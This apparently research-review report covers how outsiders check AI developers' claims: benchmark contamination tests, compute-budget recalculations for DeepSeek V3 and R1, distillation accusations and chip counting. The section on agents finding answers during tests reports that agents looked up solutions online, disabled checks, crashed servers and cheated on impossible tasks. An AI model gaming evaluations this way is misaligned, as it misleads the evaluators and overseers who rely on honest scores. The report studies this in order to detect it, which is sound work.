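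A tester can hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. Nobody can work out the option's exact wording from the question, so a match suggests the model memorised it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied this test to three American models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three supplied the hidden option much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly written questions.

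If a model can recite a question, it has almost certainly trained on it. It may also have trained on a question it cannot recite, either because the copy was reworded or because it memorised the answer but not the wording. The Minerva Math row therefore does not rule out that Qwen trained on that benchmark.

### Comparing the published order with shuffled orders

Another test uses the order in which a benchmark lists its questions. If that order is arbitrary, a model that never trained on the file has no reason to find it more likely than any other order. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. They split the file into chunks and calculate, for each chunk i,

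sᵢ = log P(published order) − average of log P(shuffled orders)

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the text. For a clean model the sᵢ should average about zero. If their average is clearly positive, the model has probably trained on the file. The tester chooses the rate of false alarms in advance, by deciding how unlikely a result must be before it counts. Few other contamination tests offer such a guarantee.

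To see how much the test misses, Oren and colleagues trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters on text containing ten benchmarks. The test missed all three benchmarks that appeared once. It detected all seven that appeared at least ten times, and each of those results had less than a one in ten billion probability of occurring by chance. In further runs, the test became reliable when a benchmark appeared about four times.

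Oren and colleagues then tested five public models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. Mistral-7B had the most suspicious result on a single benchmark, a set of science questions. A clean model would produce a result that extreme by chance about once in 1,000 tests (p = 0.001). But across nearly 40 tests of clean models, the chance of at least one such result is about 4%, and they treated it as borderline.

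The guarantee fails if the published order is not arbitrary. Oren and colleagues dropped 14 files of the MMLU benchmark because the test flagged them even for models that could not have trained on them. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and flagged all but one of the open models it tried, but those results depend on the same assumption about order. The test also misses reworded questions, and it needs token probabilities. Anyone can calculate these from published weights, but the developer of a closed model may not provide them.

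Other detectors also use token probabilities, on the theory that a model assigns unusually high probabilities to text from its training data. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that such signals can be weak in modern models and sensitive to small changes of wording. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) adds other questions from the benchmark to the prompt and checks whether the model becomes less confident about the target question, which tends to happen when it has memorised the set. This method separated training sets from unseen ones almost perfectly. However, it also reacts to training on related or synthetic data, so a positive result does not prove that the developer trained the model on the test itself.

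### Comparing questions from before and after the cut-off

If a benchmark contains questions with known dates, a tester can compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cut-off, the date its training data ends. The tester needs only the model's text output and a reliable cut-off date. A drop in scores after the cut-off suggests that the older scores partly reflect memorised answers.

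Comparing scores on older and newer questions is difficult because the questions also change from year to year. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on competition problems from before its cut-off than on newer ones, but only 29 problems, a fifth of the set, were newer. All the models tested did better on older problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but on some other competitions the pattern was mixed or reversed.

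By contrast, *Test of Time* (2025) found no drop in scores after the cut-off when it tested eight models from DeepSeek, OpenAI, Google and Meta on questions drawn from 26 months of maths and physics research papers. *InteractBench* (2026) found only gradual changes by year in the scores of six American and Chinese model configurations on programming problems. These results make large-scale memorisation of those questions less likely, but a drop could be hidden if the newer questions were easier. The cut-off date also usually comes from the developer, who may have added newer material in later stages of training.

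### Writing a fresh twin

A tester can avoid the problem of dates by writing new questions that match the old ones in style and difficulty. The best-known example is GSM1k, built to match GSM8K, OpenAI's 2021 set of primary-school maths problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write GSM1k's 1,205 problems without help from any language model (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024).

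Much of the work was matching the new problems to the old ones in difficulty. The problem writers aimed for the same number of solution steps, and the researchers discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched too. People who tried to pick the one new problem out of five were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set was not noticeably harder.

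Some models scored up to 8% lower on the twin than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps. The leading models of 2024 showed almost no gap. Their developers may have filtered the data better, or the models may have been able to solve the problems whether or not they had trained on them. Zhang and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap. A twin can show that a score is fair even if the model trained on the questions.

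A twin test works only while its questions stay private. Zhang and colleagues had to send theirs to the developers of the closed models they tested, so they kept some questions in reserve.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug reports from public software projects. A model receives a report and the unrepaired code, and hidden tests check its fix. The projects, the reports and the real fixes are online.

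OpenAI, which had curated SWE-bench Verified, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three models about the benchmark's tasks: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced real fixes or exact details of the issue reports for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number. GPT-5 had access to the correct fixes and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the conversations for leaks.

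OpenAI also found a case where memorisation seems to have helped. The hidden tests for one task require a setting called "edit_only", which is not in the bug report. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included both the setting and the software version that introduced it.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It has since estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

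*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites earlier work in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but also up to 53% on material from outside the benchmark. Much of the apparent recall may therefore have been good guessing or general knowledge of how programmers organise code.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much familiarity raises scores by disguising the benchmark. The researchers reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it, while keeping the bug and the program's behaviour the same. GPT-5.4 mini's score fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT-5.1's from 44.6% to 36.2% and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's fell by 14.4 points, but this was measured on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Of the four changes, renaming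 lowered scores the most.

The disguise might also have made the tasks harder. As a control, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini on 110 bug reports written after its release. It solved 17.3% of them, only 19 tasks, both with and without the disguise. On the original benchmark, the model lost about a quarter of its successes when the tasks were disguised. The same loss here would be four or five tasks, which chance could hide. Nor does a drop prove that a model memorised the fixes, since a programmer who knew a project well would also slow down if someone renamed everything in it.

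### Contamination and reinforcement learning

Most detectors look for text that a model predicts unusually well. Reinforcement learning leaves less of this evidence because it rewards correct answers rather than training a model to reproduce a given text. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on some of the questions from four maths and logic tests, then checked whether detectors could identify those questions. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random question used in training above a random unused one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Five earlier detectors averaged between 0.42 and 0.59 on two models.

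Tao and colleagues' own detector has the model solve a problem twice, the second time in a different way, and compares how uncertain the model was at each step of the two answers. If the patterns are very similar, the model may be stuck on a line of reasoning that training rewarded. The detector averaged 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on the other. It requires the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each step.

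An AUC of 0.70 is too low to establish that a model trained on a particular question. If the detector's scores for questions the model trained on and those it didn't form bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the unused questions will catch only about 18% of the used ones. Averaging over a whole benchmark gives a firmer result, but the tester needs comparable questions that the model certainly never trained on. *LaRA* (2026), a detector that reads a model's internal layers and so needs its weights, uses problems from AIME 2026 for this comparison.

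A developer can also use reinforcement learning to hide earlier contamination. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model on test questions with worked solutions. This raised its scores on six benchmarks by an average of 8.8 points more than the same kind of training on clean questions. The best of ten contamination detectors reached an AUC of 0.89. After a short round of reinforcement learning on clean questions, the detectors did worse, but the model kept an advantage of about five points. When they instead trained advanced reasoning models on test questions as a final step, nearly all the detectors did little better than guessing.

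They also found, more reassuringly, that using test questions only during a short round of reinforcement learning gave no significant advantage over using clean ones, though longer training might give one.

These results make it hard for a developer to prove that it did not train its model on a test. Oren and colleagues point out that someone could hide an encrypted copy of a test in a model's weights, where a checker would have almost no chance of finding it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that detectors find only past contamination, so a clean result for one model is no evidence that its successor is clean.

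### Agents that find answers during the test

An agent with internet access may look up an answer that was not in its training data. In December 2025, Hamin and Edelman published the results of a search for cheating in CAISI's old test records. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the test works. They found agents that had looked up solutions and agents that had tricked the automatic scoring.

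On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, agents succeeded by finding answers or walkthroughs online in at least 0.3% of the records. On SWE-bench Verified, at least 0.1% succeeded by looking at newer versions of the code and at least 0.2% by disabling checks. The highest rate was at least 4.8%, on an internal test where agents had to exploit a particular vulnerability but some crashed the server instead.

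Looking up answers can have a much larger effect. According to NIST's *Background* to this work, Scale AI caught models searching for benchmark answers, and their performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic measured cheating with tasks that could not be solved honestly, so any success meant the model had cheated. Some leading models cheated in most cases.

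Search results can help an agent even without giving the answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes between pages that contain both the question and the answer, pages that give only the question's context, and links that reveal only the benchmark's name.

This kind of cheating is easier to prove than memorisation, because the test records include the agent's searches and commands. Outsiders can check whether a developer's score involved such cheating only if the developer shares those records. Submitters to the SWE-bench leaderboard share theirs, and users went back through them after discovering that agents could find future versions of the code in a project's history.

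Testers also need to agree on rules for internet access. CAISI said in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. It decided to run programming tests offline, and to let models use the internet in hacking tests only to install software and visit approved sites.

### What a gap between public and held-out scores can prove

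V4 Pro scored 74% on the public SWE-bench Verified and 44% on the private PortBench. The 30-point gap is too large to be due to chance. Memorised fixes could explain part of it, but several other explanations are at least as plausible.

PortBench may be harder than SWE-bench Verified, especially for models below the top level. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which CAISI rated slightly below V4 Pro overall, had almost the same gap as V4 Pro, scoring 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 41% on PortBench. GPT-5.5's gap was only three points, but flaws in SWE-bench Verified hold down the best scores. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 often failed and found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A model that solved all the other tasks would score about 84%, and GPT-5.5 scored 81%.

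DeepSeek may also have trained V4 Pro on many other bug fixes in the same format. That would give it a real skill, but one that would help little with the rewriting PortBench requires. CAISI's general-purpose scaffold may suit V4 Pro less well on long tasks. Selective reporting can't explain this gap, since both scores come from CAISI, though it can explain why DeepSeek's own results looked better than CAISI's.

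Bayes' rule shows how far the gap should change a checker's mind:

odds of contamination after = odds before × P(gap | contaminated) / P(gap | clean)

Suppose 70% of contaminated models at V4 Pro's level would show a gap this large, and 50% of clean ones would too. These numbers are illustrative, but GPT-5.4 mini's result is a reason not to set the figure for clean models very low. The likelihood ratio is then 1.4, so a checker who initially put the chance of contamination at 50% should raise it to about 58%. The Qwen result is much stronger evidence. Suppose one contaminated model in ten would recite questions as Qwen did, while a clean model might do so one time in a thousand. The ratio would then be 100, and the same checker should move from 50% to 99%.

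Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that memory explains only a small part of V4 Pro's gap. The related model V4 Flash lost six points when they disguised SWE-bench Verified, fewer than any of the three American models they tested. V4 Pro could be different, so a tester could run it with and without the disguise on both the old tasks and a larger set of new bug reports. If the disguise lowered its score on the old tasks but not on the new ones, that would be good evidence that familiarity with the old tasks had raised its score.

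## Recalculating a stated training budget

Outsiders can rerun a benchmark fairly cheaply, but repeating a large training run would cost millions of dollars, so they usually check a training budget by calculation. They work out how much computing the model should have needed, then see whether that fits the chip time and money the developer reported. DeepSeek-V3 suits this method well because DeepSeek published almost every figure the calculation needs.

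DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the full training of V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. Pretraining took 2.664 million of the hours, and most of the rest went into extending the length of text the model can handle.

### Checking the hours

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb for training compute gives

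6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Dividing by the pretraining time gives the average speed of each chip:

3.3 × 10²⁴ / (2.664 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second

An H800 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, so utilisation was about 35%. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast, and utilisation measured against that higher peak was only about 17%. Epoch AI did the same calculation in January 2025 and got 23% because it assumed a slower version of the H800.

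These figures are all believable for a large training run. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had under-reported its costs, and thought the stated hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design. It attributed the low utilisation to communication between chips. A token's experts are usually on different chips, and sending every token to its eight experts in each layer would move about 10²⁰ bytes over the whole run. That would take more than 11 days over the slower of the cluster's two kinds of connection. Collecting the results and repeating the exchange when the model learns from its errors would multiply that time severalfold, so communication alone could have taken longer than the 55 days of pretraining. DeepSeek got around this by communicating and calculating at the same time and by favouring experts on nearby chips.

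The calculation makes DeepSeek's claim plausible but can't prove it, because outsiders can confirm only one of the three inputs, the number of parameters. Epoch AI multiplied out the dimensions in the published V3 model's configuration file and found about 653 billion parameters in the experts, which fits the stated total of 671 billion. The token count and the hours come only from DeepSeek. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens and twice as many hours, the calculated utilisation would still be 35%.

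DeepSeek could also have understated only the hours. If pretraining had taken 5.3 million GPU-hours, utilisation would have been about 17% of the 16-bit peak, which is poor but not unusual on these chips. The calculation rules out anything below about 460,000 GPU-hours, or $0.9 million, which pretraining would have needed even at the full 8-bit peak. But it sets no upper limit, so V3 could still have cost more than DeepSeek said, as the sceptics suspected.

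The recalculation also cannot show which chips DeepSeek used. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, note that the H800 has the same computing power as the restricted H100 but slower connections. So a run on H100s could have taken a similar number of hours.

Some people doubted the compute figure because V3 performed so well. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much computing and did clearly worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributed the difference to design improvements that Llama 3 lacked. DeepSeek described those improvements in its papers, so other developers can test whether they save computing. To confirm the hours themselves, a checker would need DeepSeek's records or a way to recompute part of the run.

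### What the $5.6 million leaves out

The price per hour is an assumption too. The same run would cost $4.2 million at $1.50 an hour and $8.4 million at $3. DeepSeek may not have paid rent, since Patel and colleagues report that it mostly runs its own data centres. The $5.576 million is best read as the market value of the chip time.

The figure also covers only the final run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that it excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers change one part of a design to see how much it matters. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of gathering data. It almost certainly excludes the training of the R1-series model whose reasoning DeepSeek distilled into V3, because the budget for all training after pretraining and the extension to longer texts is only 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000.

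Much of the press coverage left out these qualifications. McKenna (2025), in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, applied the figure to R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, and compared that figure with the cost of OpenAI's o1. The same article quoted the investor Gavin Baker, who had noticed the exclusions and thought a $6 million run could produce a model of R1's quality if the laboratory had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research and had access to much larger clusters.

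Patel and colleagues said $6 million was the wrong figure for V3's cost, and compared it to quoting one line of a bill of materials as the price of the product. They estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, and that operating them cost another $944 million. They based these estimates on their belief that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, which it shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it. The two companies used the chips for trading, serving users, research and training.

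The two figures are nearly 300 times apart, but they do not conflict. One is the rental value of 2,048 chips for about eight weeks, and the other is the purchase price of a fleet that DeepSeek would use for years. If the fleet really had 50,000 chips, it could supply about 438 million GPU-hours a year, and V3's training would have taken 0.6% of them. The $5.6 million is more useful to a competitor estimating the cost of training a similar model using a known method, while the larger number, though much less certain, is more useful to a government estimating what it takes to build a company like DeepSeek.

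### R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it did not say how much computing the extra training had taken. Patel and colleagues thought it withheld the figure deliberately because the real number would have revealed a larger stock of chips. DeepSeek gave a figure that September, in supplementary material to an article in *Nature*. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. It used another 5,000 GPU-hours to create training data. The table adds these hours to those for V3 and prices them all at $2 per GPU-hour.

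| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| V3 extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| V3 later training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.20 million |
| R1 data creation | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| R1 | 41,000 | $0.08 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.87 million |

The last three stages make up the $294,000 that newspapers reported as the cost of R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this excludes the roughly $6 million spent on the base model. The figure also excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek ran those experiments on A100s, older Nvidia chips that it had not previously acknowledged owning, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*.

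R1's figure is harder to check than V3's. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers to each problem and learns from the ones that score well, so the amount of computing depends on how many answers it writes. DeepSeek's January paper did not give that number. Epoch AI took it from an earlier DeepSeek paper and assumed 8,000 training steps, each with 65,536 answers of about 4,000 tokens, for a total of 2.1 trillion tokens. At 8 operations per active parameter per token, about half for writing the answer and half for learning from it, the total is 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or about $1 million at V3's utilisation. Epoch AI warned that the number of answers was its biggest source of uncertainty. It also kept the $1 million estimate for all the training that turned V3 into R1, since it could not tell whether the later stages had cost as much as the first.

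That was more than three times the figure DeepSeek later gave, and the two accounts cannot both be right. To perform 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP in R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours, each chip would have had to average about 85% of its 8-bit peak, which no one achieves in reinforcement learning. At a more realistic 5 to 20% of the 16-bit peak, R1-Zero would have used at most an eighth of the computing that Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI probably guessed the number of answers wrongly, since it had no figure for R1. But a sceptic could also take the mismatch as a sign that DeepSeek left out some of the hours.

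The $4.6 million reported for Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, is less well supported. CNBC attributed it to an unnamed source, and Moonshot said the figure was not official and that research and experiments made up much of the cost. Moonshot had published that the underlying model, K2, has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which implies 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the training speed DeepSeek achieved with V3 and a price of $2 per GPU-hour, pretraining K2 would have cost about $4.8 million.

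The close match is weak support for the reported $4.6 million. The source never said whether that figure covered K2's pretraining, the later training that turned K2 into a reasoning model, or both, and might have got it from a similar calculation. DeepSeek's figures are more useful because the company broke them down by stage and named the chips, so anyone can see which assumptions to dispute.

### Research spending in stock-market filings

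None of these figures shows how much a developer spends on computing for research before the final run. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose that spending when they listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026. A prospectus is better evidence than a technical report in one respect, because a company can face legal action for misleading investors in it.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the disclosed totals with their own estimates of what the final training runs cost. They also used an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

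| Company | Period | Research compute spending | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |

The filings supply the totals for the two Chinese companies but not the cost of each run. Denain and Wu calculated that from estimates of each model's training compute:

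cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

They assumed that the companies had trained on H800s with 16-bit numbers, apart from one MiniMax model that used 8-bit numbers. They also assumed a utilisation of 15 to 35% for pretraining and a rental price of $1.50 to $3. They ran the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from these ranges, using the same utilisation and price for every model within a run. They matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later, because companies pay for research before releasing its results.

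Uncertainty about utilisation and price alone could make an estimate like this wrong by a factor of about two in either direction. For Z.ai, that means a share of roughly 6 to 25%, which includes OpenAI's 9.6%. Utilisation in reinforcement learning is even less certain. The study's main text gives 5 to 20% and its appendix gives 1 to 10%. Using the lower range would raise the estimated cost of the final runs.

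MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost $18 million to train, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure understates the share for its other models, because the total still includes any research that MiniMax did for Hailuo. If Hailuo 02 cost $51 million, final runs would have taken about half of MiniMax's research compute.

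Z.ai's total of $216 million covers fees for outside computing services but not the cost of research on hardware that the company owned or leased. Its full research spending was therefore higher, and the share spent on final runs may have been lower than 12.3%.

Despite these problems, the study gives good reason not to treat the price of a final run as the price of developing a model. If DeepSeek had divided its spending as these three companies did, the $5.87 million for V3 and R1 would imply a research compute bill of about $26 million to $61 million. Outsiders don't know whether it did, and DeepSeek released other models in the same period. But the range is a better guide to the cost of developing the two models than either the $5.6 million or the $1.6 billion figure.

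A company behind the frontier can copy what has worked for others, so it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits that idea, but Z.ai's 12.3% does not. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

### Estimating closed models

Developers of closed models usually publish neither the parameters nor the token count, so outsiders have to estimate training compute from other information, such as a remark about cost. Patel and colleagues say that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $40 million, and the H100s cost $4 per GPU-hour and ran at 30% of their 16-bit peak, the run used about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it means $80 million, at $2 per GPU-hour and 50% of the 8-bit peak, the run used about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Both readings are reasonable, but the second estimate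 is about 13 times the first.

Outsiders can also estimate training compute from a known cluster. For example, 50,000 H100s running for three months at 40% of their 16-bit peak would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This assumes the developer used the whole cluster for one run, so the estimate will be too high if the cluster also ran experiments or served users.

A model's price and speed offer a third way in, because a model with more active parameters costs more to run. An outsider guesses the developer's profit margin, works out the number of active parameters, N, and then assumes that the developer used some typical number of training tokens per parameter, r. The token count is then r × N, so

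training compute ≈ 6 × N × (r × N) = 6rN²

Because N is squared, a modest error in the model's size becomes a large error in the compute. In the discussion that backslashN started, Nesov revised a guess for Opus 4 after Anthropic's announcement. The earlier guess was about 650 billion active parameters with 120 tokens for each, which gives 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The revised guess was 450 billion parameters with 60 tokens for each, which gives 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The compute estimate fell by three-quarters because the parameter count fell by almost a third and the number of tokens per parameter halved.

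Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same point and added that some models had used considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to backslashN, McCandlish also clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning and other later training. Without that clarification, a developer could report a low total by counting only pretraining.

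Anthropic had made an earlier correction in the same direction. It told a writer quoted in Willison (2025) that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI's estimate for R1 was also too high, if DeepSeek's figure is right. But all these corrections come from developers, who have less reason to speak up when an outside estimate is too low. The known errors therefore probably exaggerate how often outsiders guess too high.

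Someone who looks at a company's total spending could easily overestimate the size of a training run. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At 35% of an H100's 16-bit peak and $2 per GPU-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 80 million GPU-hours and costs $160 million, less than 2% of that quarter's spending. Anthropic could afford far larger runs than it says it carried out, so its total spending is little help in checking what it says about their size.

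Anthropic's position on regulation gives some reason to believe the compute figure it reports. A company could gain from reporting less than 10²⁶ FLOP if it wanted to escape a threshold set there, but since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers' models to 10²⁵ FLOP, according to IT之家. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Anthropic still has a motive to report low figures, though, because a reputation for efficiency is good for business.

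Better evidence would have to come from inside the developer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its computing, and describes a plan to give outside evaluators access to internal systems so they can monitor such figures. They could then compare the reported compute with records of the training runs, rather than guess at prices and model sizes.

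### Distillation as an unstated resource

A developer that trains on the outputs of a stronger model benefits from computing that someone else paid for. That computing does not appear in the developer's own GPU-hours, so an accurate budget can still understate what the result would cost to achieve independently.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. The evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but other improvements also contributed. The reduction can be much larger on a single benchmark. DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. Epoch AI found that the resulting gain on the MATH benchmark was equivalent to orders of magnitude more pretraining,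 while the gain on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond was equivalent to only several times more.

Distillation needs little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning ability to other models, though small models gain less of it. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch AI also warns that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks and less well in general, which could be one reason Chinese models trail further on private tests.

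The most direct evidence of distillation by Chinese companies comes from American developers' logs. In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Denain and Wu report that it attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than to either of the others. Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, or about 7,700 per exchange. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, they would cost $1 million, which is small compared with MiniMax's research budget but would add noticeably to the cost of a training run priced like V3's.

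Logs are good evidence that someone sent the requests but weaker evidence of who sent them, especially if the requests came through intermediaries. They cannot show what the customer did with the answers. A company might collect a rival's outputs to compare models and never train on them. Outsiders also have to take the logs on trust from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused.

In November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report that went further. They concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities taken from American models, citing federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect those models' outputs. The committees had access to classified briefings, so they may have seen stronger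 evidence than the public has. But "much" is imprecise, and proof that a company collected outputs does not show how far they improved its models. The committees also say that the Chinese state subsidises computing for leading developers. If so, the price a developer pays may understate the resources it uses, even when it distils nothing.

DeepSeek has denied part of the charge. In the *Nature* article on R1, its researchers said that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from other models, according to Particle.news' *Nature Publishes DeepSeek R1 Paper, Detailing $294,000 Training and H800 Cluster*. They accepted that the base model's training data probably included some AI-generated text from the web. That statement predates Anthropic's accusation and concerns only R1, so it does not address a claim about later models.

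The web text also makes distillation hard to prove from a model's behaviour. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. Z.ai may have trained GLM-5 on Claude's answers, but the model could also have picked up the habit from conversations with Claude posted online. Denain and Wu treat the habit as very weak evidence of distillation.

Several researchers doubted that distillation could explain the results of Kimi K3, the model Moonshot released in July 2026. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, who said the results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone". Anika Somaia, also of Google DeepMind, argued that a shortage of chips had pushed Moonshot to build more efficient training software. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis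 credited a small, very talented team and its research on reinforcement learning, model design and data.

One technical reason to agree with them is that developers usually need large-scale reinforcement learning to get good reasoning across many kinds of task. Epoch AI notes that copying another model's answers is not a full substitute. But Bakker objects only to distillation as the whole explanation, and it could still have saved Moonshot a good deal of computing. The reactions also came within days of K3's launch, before outsiders had tested the model thoroughly.

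Measuring how much distillation contributed would require training the same model with and without the borrowed outputs. Moonshot could do this at a smaller scale, but outsiders don't have its training data. Patel also pointed out that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad. Some of the computing for K3 may therefore have been done in data centres outside China, and a count of the chips inside the country would miss it.

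## Counting chips through sales, smuggling cases and job advertisements

A developer can't do more computing than its chips allow, whatever it says about its budget, so an outsider who knew how many chips a company or country had could work out an upper limit on what it could have trained. Analysts have estimated the number of chips more closely than one might expect, because few companies can make advanced AI chips.

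### Where the chips come from

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the main companies that frontier AI chips depend on. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic, the part of a chip that does the calculating. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the logic. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins logic and memory together. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex.

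AI chips are easier to count at memory and packaging plants than at logic plants, because an inspector would have fewer other customers to rule out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of each component went to the four leading American chip designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. They used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, since phones and PCs need those too. But they used 80 to 85% of TSMC's advanced packaging after that capacity expanded, and nearly all the high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025.

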